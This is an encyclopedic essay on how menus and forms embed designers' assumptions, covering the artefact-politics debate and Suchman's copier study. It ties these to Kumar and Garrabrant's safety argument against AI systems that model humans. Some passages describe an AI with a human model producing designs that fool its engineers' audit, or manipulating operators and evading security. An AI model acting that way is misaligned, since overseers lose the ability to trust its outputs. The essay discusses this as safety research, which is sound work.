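# Values embedded in interface design and menus of permitted choices

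## Menus, form fields and AI confined to one domain

A menu, in computing, is a list of choices that a program shows its user. Someone writes the list in advance and has to guess what people will want. Forms and ready-made requests involve the same kind of guess. They save users effort and give the software tidy input, but they also fix in advance what a user can ask for. Philosophers, sociologists, psychologists and designers have studied whether such guesses carry values and whether they change what people request. These questions also matter in artificial intelligence (AI), because some safety researchers would like powerful AI systems to know little about human beings, and a menu seems a convenient way to give such a system tasks.

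### What the author of a form settles in advance

Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs most of London's transport, has a journey planner on its website. The March 2025 version of the planner's form, *Journey preferences*, reflected many decisions about what passengers could choose. Users fill in each field of a form either by picking from a fixed list or by free entry, which means typing whatever they like. In TfL's form, the start and end of the journey took free entry, and nearly everything else came from a list. Passengers could pick a date within the next thirty days, a time in quarter-hour steps, any of ten kinds of transport, one of three walking speeds, and one of twelve limits on walking time, from five minutes to an hour.

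One field begins with the words "Show me" and offers the fastest routes, the routes with fewest changes or the routes with least walking. These three choices are its option set, the complete list of choices that an interface lets a user make at one point. A passenger cannot ask for the cheapest route, the quietest route or the one with the best-lit walk at the end. The form also has no residual category, which is an "other" option for anything the list leaves out. "Tube" is a single tick-box, so a passenger cannot exclude one crowded line without excluding the whole Underground.

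The designers also chose how to group the options. Step-free travel is under "Access options", in a list that opens with "No accessibility requirement", while fewest changes is under "Show me". They treated avoiding stairs as a need and avoiding changes as a preference, a distinction that may seem odd to a traveller with two heavy suitcases.

Several fields are written in the passenger's voice. "I only want to walk for a maximum of" comes before the twelve time limits, and "I'd rather walk if it makes my journey quicker" is a complete sentence that the passenger can only accept or leave alone. These fields are small templates, which are requests that someone wrote in advance with a few slots for the user to fill.

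A form also has defaults, the options that take effect if the user does nothing. According to TfL's *Journey Planner* (2015), the planner began in July 2015 to show bus-only, cycling, hire-bike and walking journeys by default beside the fastest public transport journey. Users still had to press further buttons to see routes with full step-free access, least walking or fewest changes. Notes on npm, a public store of JavaScript code, list more defaults for a package that sends requests to the planner: the search looks for the quickest journey, treats a stated time as the departure time, and covers only London. A passenger who changes no settings is therefore treated as wanting the fastest route. Philosophers dispute whether this makes speed a value of the form or only of the people who wrote it.

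### Domain-restricted AI and human models

A domain-restricted AI is a system built to work on only one subject. Protein structure is the usual example. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has a public database of more than 200 million predicted structures. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes domain-restricted systems as strong predictors for particular scientific problems, better for narrowing a search than for settling a question.

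The opposite is general-purpose AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. The border between the two is not firm. They count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt a model of molecular structure to many jobs, such as predicting where a drug will bind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by contrast, gives self-driving cars as its example of narrow systems, although a self-driving car has to predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do and AlphaFold does not. The number of tasks a system can perform is therefore a poor guide to how much information about people it contains, which depends on the subject it deals with.

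A human model is anything in an AI system that represents human preferences, approval, thought or behaviour. It may be a separate component, such as a program that predicts whether a person would approve of a described outcome, or knowledge spread through a system that nobody set out to teach about people.

Today's leading systems have plenty of both. As Bengio and colleagues explain, developers train them on an immense number of examples from across the internet. Much of that material is people writing about people. Developers often then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the systems directly on approval by rewarding outputs people prefer and penalising those they do not.

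Restricted systems nevertheless remain common in science. Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, note that specialised chemistry models are widely used in medicinal, environmental and materials research. They compared specialised and general models by giving each system 60 molecules with known properties and asking it to predict the properties of others. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra beat the best chemistry model on five of the six tasks, for example by 0.97 to 0.63 on the energy released when a molecule dissolves in water. It lost the sixth, on blocking a particular enzyme, by 0.47 to 0.70. On the one property for which the researchers supplied more data, the chemistry models almost caught up at 1,000 molecules,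 and the best of them reached 0.97 with 10,000.

Their explanation is that the specialised models had learned mainly from molecular structures, while the general ones had also been trained on text about chemical properties and laws. The specialised models therefore lacked knowledge of chemistry, not psychology, so the result does not show that a system needs a model of humans to do chemistry well. It does show why restriction is difficult in practice. Much of what people know about molecules is in human-written texts, so a developer who wants a system to learn the chemistry without learning about people has to separate the two somehow.

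### The case for leaving people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They observed that most practical proposals for making AGI safe have the system learn what people want from what people say, do or approve of. They gave several reasons for developing designs that don't rely on this, and asked for more engineering work on them alongside the designs that do.

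Their main example is a city that wants an AGI to design its mass transit system. The engineers are fairly confident, but not certain, that the system is safe. They run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, on data for an imaginary city, and then on stranger data to see whether it still works well. The system produces sensible-looking designs with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

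Kumar and Garrabrant answer that much depends on whether the system contains a human model. The engineers can only judge whether a design looks good to them. If the system models transit but not the engineers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models what people approve of, it may have found a design that suits the engineers better than it suits the passengers.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, makes the point exact. Write G for "the design is good" and L for "the design looks good to the engineers". Then

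P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G)]

The key term is P(L | not G), the chance that a bad design passes inspection. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all candidate designs are good and that every good one passes. If one bad design in ten also passes, a design that looks good has about a 91 per cent chance of being good. If eight bad designs in ten pass, that chance drops to about 56 per cent. A system's knowledge of its judges can push the pass rate for bad designs from the lower figure towards the higher one. This can happen without anything like an intention to deceive, as long as training favoured whatever people approved of and good-looking bad designs are easier to produce than good ones.

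Kumar and Garrabrant describe the loss as the audit no longer being independent of what it audits. They compare it to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the material, so that the higher the score, the less the examiner can learn from it. They concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. Engineers who reject a bad design will repair the system, and over many rounds of repair they may select for designs that fool them. But this pressure acts only once per round, whereas a system with a human model can be under it throughout its search for an answer.

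Another reason is the risk of bugs. If a programming error left a system pursuing some goal without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the goal were abstract, such as solving puzzles, than close to human preferences, because a mistake as small as a reversed sign would make a system that seeks what people value seek the opposite. A sign error of this kind occurred in 2019, when OpenAI was training a version of its GPT-2 language model on human ratings and a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English. The harm was slight, but a system with no record of what the raters disliked could not have gone wrong in this way.

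A related worry is that a system that needs to hide its activity, get around security or manipulate its operators will do so more easily if it has a good model of human psychology. Kumar and Garrabrant add that if a system accurately encodes its makers' values and cares about them, outsiders have something to threaten. More speculatively, they worry that a detailed enough model of a person might itself deserve moral consideration, and that predicting people might produce agent-like parts inside the system, though they think the added chance of the latter is small.

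All of this is argument, and its proponents say they do not mean it to be decisive. The audit argument seems the strongest, since it does not depend on a malfunction or a hostile machine. But it assumes a system that is really ignorant of its judges, and critics doubt that such a system could be useful.

### Handing over a task without a conversation

Kumar and Garrabrant see a serious difficulty in specifying tasks for a system that knows nothing about people. A system that models people can draw on their preferences to work out what a useful result would be. For a system that doesn't, a person, or another system that also lacks such models, has to turn each useful task into a well-specified one that makes no reference to human wishes. Explicit specifications tend to leave out things that people care about.

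Ordinary language is an awkward way to instruct an AI confined to one domain. A system must learn English to follow requests in free English, and the obvious way to teach it is to train it on text that people wrote. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in a computer-generated virtual world.

A menu seems to avoid this. The package on npm shows what a journey request contains: an eight-digit date, a four-digit time, a list of transport modes, and a preference such as "leastinterchange". The request doesn't include the reason for the preference. One passenger may have a bad knee, another may have three small children, and a third may simply hate changing trains, but the software receives the same word from all of them. Each has translated a human reason into a code about routes that the designer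 prepared beforehand. People did all of the translation, which is one of the two ways that Kumar and Garrabrant allow.

But the code exists only because a designer thought that some passengers would mind changing trains. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem with their own proposal, noting that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal at least a little about the human motives behind them. A transit system is for human use, so it is hard to specify one without saying something about its users. An abstract puzzle can also reveal something about whoever set it, especially if they adjusted it to stand in for a human problem. A menu could well reveal more than a single task, since it lists everything its author expected people to want.

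### Where an assumption can sit

A designer's assumption built into a menu may affect only the interface, or it may also affect the requests and choices that the interface produces, or the trained system. The following sections test each possibility, because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

An assumption belongs to the interface only when it shapes what users see without changing what they ask for. TfL's public planner form lets passengers name a place to travel via, but not a place to avoid. A second planner form that TfL hosts, in a build dated July 2026, offers "not via" and a list of fare zones to avoid. The restriction makes no difference to passengers who never wanted to avoid anywhere. If the same routing software serves both forms, the restriction belongs to the public form alone, and TfL could lift it by redesigning the page.

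If the form has no option for avoiding a place, the recorded request omits that wish. It also omits a preference for fewer changes if the passenger left the default setting in place. Redesigning the page would help future passengers, but it would not correct the requests already on record, which look exactly like those of people who wanted speed.

An assumption built into a menu does not necessarily reach the trained system. Software that carries out requests without learning from them is unchanged by them. Assumptions enter when developers train on the requests or use the menu to decide which tasks to train for. Even then, the assumptions need not be about people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a method called SINDy, which finds the equations of a changing physical system by picking a few terms from a library of candidate functions. The library is a kind of option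 set, and whoever compiles it is making a guess about nature.

Suppose the engineers in Kumar and Garrabrant's city want a system with no human model, so they train it on ten years of requests to the journey planner instead of on anything people wrote. The requests cover speed, changes and walking, but none asks for a quiet carriage or a cheap fare, because the form gave passengers no way to ask for these. A system that learned from these records what a good network provides would still have acquired a small human model, and part of that model would describe the person who designed the form.

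## Arguments over whether designed objects carry values

A system can learn about a form's designer from the form's records only if the form carries some trace of the designer. Many people find it obvious that forms do. Others think this idea confuses objects with the people who make them. They hold the neutrality thesis, which says that values belong to the people who make and use a tool and never to the tool. Philosophers and sociologists have mostly debated this using bridges, guns and sea walls as examples, but their arguments also apply to lists of options.

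### Winner's two claims

The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), argued that technical objects can have political qualities. He defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people. He accepted that social and economic forces shape technology, but he criticized scholars who traced an invention to the powerful people behind it and then stopped, as if the invention itself made no difference.

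Winner claimed that the design of a particular object can settle an issue in a community that a different design would have settled another way. He also claimed that some technologies require or strongly favour a particular form of authority, however people design them.

One of his examples of design settling an issue is the Chicago factory where Cyrus McCormick II made harvesting machines. In the mid-1880s, McCormick spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for its foundry. The machines produced worse castings at a higher cost, and the company gave them up after three years. But unskilled men could operate them, and by then McCormick had used them to destroy the skilled moulders' union, as he had intended.

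Designed objects can disadvantage people without anyone planning it. Winner points out that American buses, buildings and pavements long kept many disabled people out of public life, more through neglect than intention. He also discusses a tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. It saved five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large growers. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. As far as Winner knew, nobody thought the developers had plotted this.

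The claim about authority has a strict version and a looser one. In the strict version, a technology cannot work in practice without certain social arrangements. Friedrich Engels thought this of cotton mills, where workers had to keep the steam engine's hours no matter who owned the factory. Winner thought it of the atom bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command under any government. In the looser version, a technology suits one arrangement better than others. Some supporters of solar power, for example, say it suits local democracy.

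TfL's decision to offer fast routes and not cheap ones is a design choice that it could reverse while keeping the menu. Menus in general seem to suit central control without requiring it. Somebody has to decide what goes on a fixed list, and the people choosing from it usually have no say, but software could let passengers propose new entries and vote on them. Winner wrote about hardware, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman later asked his question about the categories in office software.

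### Robert Moses's bridges

The essay's best-known example is the low overpasses on Long Island, east of New York City. Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, laid out landscaped roads there called parkways. About two hundred low overpasses cross them, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. According to Winner, Moses chose the height to keep buses off the parkways, and so to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

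Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges found that Caro's version rested on two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer whom Moses had supposedly told to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, who recalled buying a yardstick, measuring a bridge at eleven feet and drawing his own conclusion. Joerges could find no earlier source for the motive.

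Joerges also had a more mundane explanation for the bridges' height. Park authorities across the United States already barred buses and lorries from parkways, with the apparent exception of the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Higher bridges would have cost a great deal and benefited only banned vehicles. The parkways also did not control access to the coast, since Long Island had ordinary roads and, from 1877, a railway. In a 1951 report, Moses himself blamed an 80-cent fare for sending low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island instead of better beaches. Joerges was not trying to clear the name of Moses, whom he called an "undemocratic scoundrel". He concluded more generally that the power of built things comes from who has the right to use and control them, and hardly ever from their shape.

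Woolgar and Cooper (1999) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, which printed a timetable of buses to Jones Beach. Berry (2015) recalled on a historians' mailing list that they had discussed publishing the timetable on its own as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". Yet they did not consider the matter closed. In their view, nobody had established what Moses really intended, or was close to doing so. They compared the story to an urban legend, which persists however often it is debunked, and held that objects in general are ambivalent, open to more than one account of what they do.

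In *Scams cannot be busted* (1999), Joerges denied that he had offered a definitive version of the bridge story. He did not think it was an urban legend, because urban legends have no known author. His main objection was to Winner's general view of technical objects, which he doubted for all such objects, not just bridges. He also expected people to cite the story less in future, but the US transport secretary, Pete Buttigieg, repeated it in 2021.

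Newer evidence is mixed. History News Network's *Fact Check*, an extract from a Washington Post investigation of Buttigieg's remark, reports that Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, measured 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway and 20 on other parkways of the time. The Southern State bridges were lower, usually by a foot or more according to Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*. Campanella, who had doubted the story, concluded that Shapiro was right. But the historian Kenneth Jackson told the Post that the landscape architect in charge of the bridge designs had attributed the height to cost. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, adds that a bus company ran several daily routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach in the summer of 1937. It also argues that most of the people low bridges would have shut out at the time were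 working-class whites.

Campanella's figures undermine Joerges's claim that Moses built like any other parks commissioner. The bridges were probably unusually low, and Moses may well have wanted them to exclude people, though the figures cannot show why he built them lower. The timetables show that buses reached the beach, but not that they went by parkway. The bridges probably kept away few people whom the bus ban and the fares had not already put off.

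Much of Winner's argument survives even if the story is false. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *The Public Thing*, accepts that it is false and still uses it to illustrate that objects can have political consequences, whether or not anyone intends them. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, argues that defenders of neutrality usually say objects *cannot* carry values, so one merely possible counterexample is enough to refute them. This is fair, but an imaginary bridge doesn't show how often real designs work this way.

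Winner's other cases matter more than the bridges to the question of whether designed objects carry values. In the discussion that Berry joined, James Sumner pointed out that Winner's essay has only three paragraphs on the bridges, and said that its argument about nuclear power had always seemed stronger to him. Winner's example of disabled people is probably the best reply to Joerges. A flight of steps keeps out a wheelchair user without any rule about who may enter, and this kind of exclusion is neither rare nor trivial.

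### The neutrality thesis and its critics

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gives the fullest defence of neutrality in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) reconstructs his argument from two premises. The first is that objects carry values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the objects. The second is that people cannot do this. The conclusion is that objects carry no values, or carry them only in a trivial sense.

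Pitt asks critics to take the plans of one of Moses's overpasses and point to the value. They can point to the number for the bridge's height, but the plans also give the depth of the roadbed, which nobody calls a value. The finished bridge has bricks and stones, and Pitt asks whether the values have colours and how much they weigh. He adds that people see different things in the same object. A football stadium may mean prestige to a university president and a step towards a professional career to a player, so it is hard to say whose values the stadium would contain.

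Pitt's argument is less flippant than it sounds, and the dispute over Moses supports it. People who call the bridges racist rely on what Shapiro told Caro, which is evidence about Moses rather than the bridges. If new documents proved that Moses only wanted to save money, the bridges would cease to be racist even though they had not physically changed. The same applies to menus, since someone who reads the journey planner's code will find the word "leastinterchange" but no values.

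One reply is that some objects have a purpose that cannot be separated from a value. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, whose 2014 chapter Miller discusses, contrast a knife with a sea dike. A knife cuts, and whether that is good depends on what someone cuts with it. A dike protects people from flooding, which is nearly the same as keeping them safe. On their account, an object embodies a value if its designers meant it to serve that value and it can do so when people use it properly. A dike too weak to hold back the sea would fail this test, and so would a natural sandbank that held back the sea, because nobody designed it.

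Miller disputes both of Pitt's premises. A value can be present without anyone noticing it, as when a city divides its benches with high bars so that homeless people cannot lie down. And people often can identify values, for instance from design documents. The designers of one computer game for teaching girls to program wrote autonomy and gender equity into theirs, as value-sensitive design recommends. Miller then offers a test based on the object itself. An object embodies a value if one of its functions involves the value, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

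The last condition is hard to meet. A council could say, perhaps truthfully, that the bars on its benches help older people stand up. But Miller offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so an object that fails it may still carry a value. He also explains that the question matters because objects last, and values built into them can go on having effects long after the builders have gone.

Heyndels agrees that objects can carry values but thinks that Miller's arguments do not defeat Pitt's. Heyndels thinks Pitt's mistake is to describe objects in purely physical terms. A list of a bridge's heights and materials leaves out that it is a bridge, because being a bridge depends on what people made it to do. Functions have no colour or weight, but investigators can discover the functions of artefacts much as biologists discover those of organs. Harmful functions that nobody intended can also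 make an object value-laden.

This seems right, but the investigator has to look beyond the object to its makers and users, and Pitt could reply that this was his point. The two could agree on every fact about a bridge and still disagree about whether the value is *in* it.

Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, raises a different objection to accounts based on designers' intentions. Such accounts make an object's values hard to discover and do not allow those values to change. Klenk instead bases an object's values on its affordances, the actions it makes more likely in given circumstances. On this view, the values a menu of choices carries can change without anyone editing it, if its users or their situation change.

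*(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) summarises Jenny Davis's vocabulary for the strength of such effects. An object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. A low bridge, for example, allows cars and refuses buses. In these terms, a fixed list refuses whatever it leaves out, which is about as strong as an effect can be, while a default only encourages the preselected option.

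Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, reassess an exchange between Pitt and David Morrow. Morrow restated the neutrality thesis as a claim about outcomes, that a new technology does harm overall only if its users have bad preferences. He argued that this is false, because a device that makes it easier to act selfishly or short-sightedly can leave everyone worse off even if nobody wishes any harm. For example, if a journey planner sent every passenger down the fastest line, that line could become the slowest. Morrow's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on any view about where values reside.

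Longo and Coeckelbergh think that philosophers have paid too much attention to the immediate effects of single objects. They argue that technologies also help to determine what people can treat as a public question. Passengers who have used the same journey planner for years may come to think of a journey as a matter of minutes, changes and walking, and no longer notice that they cannot ask for anything else. Longo and Coeckelbergh add that social media algorithms adjust themselves constantly, so a bridge that stands unchanged for decades is a poor model for them. Their case is conceptual, and only a study of real users could show whether menus narrow people's wishes in this way.

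### The user whom designers imagine

The sociologist Madeleine Akrich argued in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992) that designers imagine future users with particular tastes, skills and motives, and then build the object to suit them. She called the result a script, after the film script that gives each actor a part. One of her examples was a solar lighting kit that French designers made for places without mains electricity. They gave it fixed-length cables and non-standard plugs so that buyers could not interfere with it. The designers had imagined a user who would leave the wiring alone, but real buyers had rooms of different sizes and could not easily lengthen a cable or have a local electrician do it with ordinary parts.

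Akrich compared the imagined user with the actual one, because a script is easiest to see when people fail to follow it. This partly meets Pitt's demand for evidence because, although nobody can physically measure a script, observers can watch a buyer struggle with a plug.

Steve Woolgar had earlier spent time inside a company developing a new range of microcomputers. *Configuring the User* (1990) describes how its staff decided who the user was and limited what that user could do, a process he called configuring. Departments disagreed about what users wanted. The company also ran usability trials, in which staff watched outsiders use the machine. Woolgar thought these trials tested the outsiders as well, since staff were checking whether they behaved like the users the company had in mind. Akrich treats a script as something designers put into an object and a researcher can recover. Woolgar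 instead compared the machine to a text, which its makers try to get people to read in a certain way, though they don't always succeed.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum focused more on who is disadvantaged. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), they called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. The discrimination must be both systematic and unfair, so a form that inconveniences everyone equally is badly designed but not biased. They then classified bias by its origin.

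Preexisting bias comes from attitudes and practices that existed before the system, whether society's or an individual designer's. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers handle them. A small screen, for example, can show only a few flights at a time, and travel agents tended to book from the first screenful, so airlines whose flights appeared later lost business. Emergent bias appears only in use, when knowledge, values or the system's users have changed. One example is the American scheme that matches new doctors to hospitals. Its original procedure served couples badly, which hardly mattered until more women entered medicine and more couples applied together.

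### One list with three histories

The table uses a hypothetical version of TfL's "Show me" field, a drop-down list that still has three entries and none for the best-lit walk. It gives the list three invented histories and shows what follows on each account.

| Account | Prejudice: a manager rejects a "best-lit" option, believing that nervous people should stay at home after dark | Missing data: staff want the option, but the software has no information about street lighting | Later change: all streets have lights when staff write the list, and councils later switch them off at midnight |
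|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | The manager has a value and the list has none | The list has none | The list has none |
| Van de Poel and Kroes | The list carries the manager's value if it does keep people at home | No value of this kind | No value of this kind |
| Miller | Doubtful, because there are other good reasons for a short list | Fails the test | Fails the test |
| Heyndels | Yes, through the function that the manager intended | Possibly, through a harm that nobody intended | Possibly, once the lights are off |
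| Klenk | Depends on what the list makes likelier | Depends on what the list makes likelier | The answer can change when the lights go off |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Preexisting bias, if the result is unfair | Technical bias, if the result is unfair | Emergent bias, if the result is unfair |

The passenger sees the same three entries in all three cases. For van de Poel and Kroes, whether the list carries values depends on what the manager intended. On Klenk's account, the answer can change without anyone at TfL doing anything. Winner would probably call the list political in every case, since he thought neglect was enough to make a design political. Joerges would ask who has the authority to add a fourth entry.

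Akrich's idea shows, as the table does not, that the user in the script can differ from the user the designers imagined. In every version, the script is for a passenger who chooses routes by time, changes or walking. In the missing-data version, however, the staff had a different passenger in mind but could not include that passenger in the script. Woolgar would want to see how TfL tested the page, and whether anyone who asked about lighting got an answer or was reminded to pick from the list.

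### Designer, effect and object

People who say that a menu has values built into it may mean that its designer held a value, that the menu has an effect, or that the menu itself carries the value. Each claim needs different evidence. Interviews, letters and minutes can show what a designer valued, though in Moses's case two interviews proved to be weak evidence. Showing an effect requires comparing what people do with different designs. Campanella's measurements could not do this because they do not show who would have gone to Jones Beach if the bridges had been higher. No measurement can settle whether the object itself carries the value, because that depends on what one counts as carrying.

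One of these claims can also be true when another is false. The prejudiced manager's list has no effect if nobody wants a well-lit route. The tomato harvester had large effects that its developers do not seem to have wanted.

The question about AI is whether the requests, and a system trained on them, would have been different if the designer had assumed something else about users. Answering it requires the claims about the designer and the effect, joined by a causal link, but not the claim that the object carries a value. Even if Pitt is right about menus, a system trained on what people picked from one could still end up with a human model. The designer's assumption doesn't have to be a value either. The belief that some passengers dislike changing trains is a guess about facts, not a moral judgment, and such a model consists of beliefs like this.

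In the missing-data history, TfL's staff correctly believed that some passengers wanted well-lit streets, but the records contain no such request. A system trained on those records could carry the assumption that passengers do not care about lighting, even though none of its designers made that assumption.

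## Field studies of two early AI systems that worked through menus

Tracing an assumption from a designer through a menu into a request requires someone to observe people as they write the menu or use it. Anthropologists did this in two early AI projects. In the early 1980s, Lucy Suchman filmed people using a program that gave instructions for using a photocopier. About a decade later, Diana Forsythe was on a team building a system for people with migraine. Each system dealt with a single subject and took nearly all its input from menus. Programmers wrote the rules of both by hand, and neither system learned from its users, so these cases can show an assumption in an interface or a request, but not in a trained system.

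### Bluebonnet's questions about a copying job

Users of a large Xerox photocopier had complained that it was too complicated, which puzzled its designers. Suchman watched new users in offices for about 20 hours and found them visibly confused, as she was. Xerox's Palo Alto research centre then built an experimental help system for the copier, called Bluebonnet, based on an analysis of inexperienced users by Suchman and her colleague Henderson.

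Fikes (1983) set out the design in *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System*, the slides for a talk. He wrote that the copier's own control panel required people to know the machine already, and that its questions were confusing if the original was bound like a book. Bluebonnet asked users only to describe the original and the copies they wanted. For instance, it asked whether the copies should be on standard paper, where the panel made users choose the top or bottom paper tray. It supplied default answers, and users could answer in any order and change any answer. It also hid questions that didn't apply, so someone copying a bound book never had to say whether the originals were two-sided.

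Rules then turned the answers into a procedure. If the original was bound and could not be taken apart, the rules selected the Bound Document Aid, a part of the copier where the user laid pages on a glass plate by hand. The copier could not make two-sided copies directly from a bound document, so the program told the user to first make a single-sided copy of the whole document, and then use this unbound master as the original for the two-sided copies. The copier could not staple uncollated copies at all, so the program explained this and proposed changing the answer on stapling to "no".

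Fikes noted that users' descriptions of a task evolve as they discover what the copier can do, what it can't do and what takes extra time, and he wanted the program to help them decide. But the changes he listed all come from learning about the copier, not from having already done part of the job. Suchman's tapes show why this omission mattered.

### What the copier could detect

For *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) filmed first-time users of the help system. She encouraged them to work in pairs because people sharing a task have to tell each other what they think is going on, and the tape would record what they said. She chose tasks she had seen give new users trouble and left people alone with the machine.

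She transcribed the tapes in four columns. The first held what users did that the machine could not detect, and the second held what it could. The third held what the machine showed users, and the fourth gave the designer's reason for showing it. Much of what users did fell into the first column. The copier registered opened and closed covers, paper in some of its trays, and selections on the screen, but not what users said or read. It also could not detect whether a document was on the glass or what was printed on it.

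The designers made up for this with the users' answers. The program used the answers to fill in a job description, used the description to select a plan, and displayed the plan as a series of instructions. The designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was carrying out the plan, so they could interpret each signal from the machine by its place in that plan. They took a closed cover, for example, to mean that the user had positioned a document and was ready to print.

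The plan was therefore the program's only representation of what its user was trying to do. It was a model of a human, though a very limited one, in a system that otherwise contained facts about paper trays and staples. In Akrich's terms the plan was a script, but the user chose the role by filling in a form.

To decide what to display, the program started at the last step of the plan and worked backwards. Each step had a list of conditions, such as a closed cover, and if one was not met, the program returned to the step that would meet it. This often worked well. One pair found that their original was larger than standard paper and started again with a reduced size. Their document was still on the glass and the cover was still closed. The program had no record that they had put the document there earlier, but because the cover was closed, it skipped the instructions for positioning the document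 and displayed the instruction to press Start.

### A bound document that was no longer bound

Later in the same session, the same method failed. The pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. They made the unbound master and went on to the two-sided copies, but the pages came out in the wrong order, so they tried again. The machine could not detect the error, and the users did not change the job description because their goal was still the same.

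| What the users did | What the program registered | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Started the job again with the original still described as bound | A job with a bound original | Displayed the instructions for opening the Bound Document Aid |
| Waited for the Start button, since they had already made the master | Nothing | Left the same instructions on the screen |
| Looked at the job description again and went ahead without changing it | The same job | Displayed the same instructions |
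| Opened the Bound Document Aid and closed it, hoping the program would take the step as done | An opening and a closing | Displayed the next instruction, then went back to the earlier one |
| Returned to the job description and answered that the original was not bound | A job with an unbound original | Switched to the plan for unbound originals |

One of the users had expected the program to continue once "it realizes that we've done all that". After several seconds of inactivity, they decided that something was wrong. Suchman points out that their trick failed only because they moved the wrong part, and that opening and closing the document cover inside the Bound Document Aid would have got them past the instruction. Eventually one of them worked out that they should answer "no" to the question about binding, and the other agreed, saying "Not anymore."

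The designers had assumed that one answer could describe both the user's overall purpose and the stage the user had reached. The pair's answer, "bound", described the document they wanted to copy but not the sheets they were about to feed into the machine. The program treated everything they did afterwards according to that answer, so it counted opening a lid as a step towards copying a book.

This pair had the right option on the menu from the start, unlike a journey planner user who wants a well-lit route, so a longer list would not have helped. The problem arose because users gave the answer only once, at the beginning, and whether it was still true depended on what they had done since.

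A programmer could have fixed this fault by adding a question, shown whenever someone restarted a job, about whether they already had a master copy. Suchman argues that there will always be another such case. She begins with Thomas Gladwin's comparison of two kinds of navigator. A European navigator plots a course and tries to stay on it, while a navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an objective and responds to wind, waves and stars as they come, so he can't describe his course in advance. Suchman thinks all human action is really of the second kind. Plans help people talk about what they are doing, but they have to be vague, because people can't foresee the circumstances in which they will carry them out.

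Other moments on the tapes support her. Two users needed to know which part of the machine was the document cover, but the help text for that step gave the reason for closing it, which was to provide an eyeshield. Another time, users closed the entire Bound Document Aid instead of the cover inside it. In response, the program went back to an earlier instruction, and they took the change of screen to mean they had done the right thing.

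These cases show that designers fail to foresee some of what users will do. They are weaker evidence for her larger claim that the trouble comes from treating plans as the basis of action at all. A copier with a longer memory and a sensor under the glass would have relied on fewer assumptions, and might have avoided this breakdown while still working from a plan.

The tapes are very good evidence of how an assumption caused trouble. Suchman recorded both what the users were trying to do and what the machine registered, so she could identify which answer caused the trouble and when it stopped being true. The tapes don't show how common such trouble was, because she deliberately chose first-time users and difficult tasks. She also chose not to run a controlled experiment, because she thought it was too early to decide which conditions were worth varying. Someone would have had to compare the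 question about binding with a different question to find out how much time or paper it wasted.

### What the migraine team expected patients to ask

Suchman studied the copier system in use. Forsythe helped build the system she studied, so she saw more of how assumptions got into it. Suchman later criticised the categories in The Coordinator, an office message program.

The migraine project at the University of Pittsburgh started from the fact that patients learn little from their doctors. In an earlier study of 21 consultations, doctors had asked 91 per cent of the 771 questions. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) describes a program meant to fill this gap. It would take a patient's history before the appointment and summarise it for the doctor. After the appointment, it would explain the diagnosis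 and treatment and answer the patient's questions. Unlike Bluebonnet, the program covered a subject that includes people, so it was bound to contain a good deal of information about them.

At first, the team expected patients to want mostly textbook information about the physiology of migraine and the side effects of drugs. It also expected them to know rather little about their condition, so it planned a conventional tutoring program. Neurologists confirmed both expectations.

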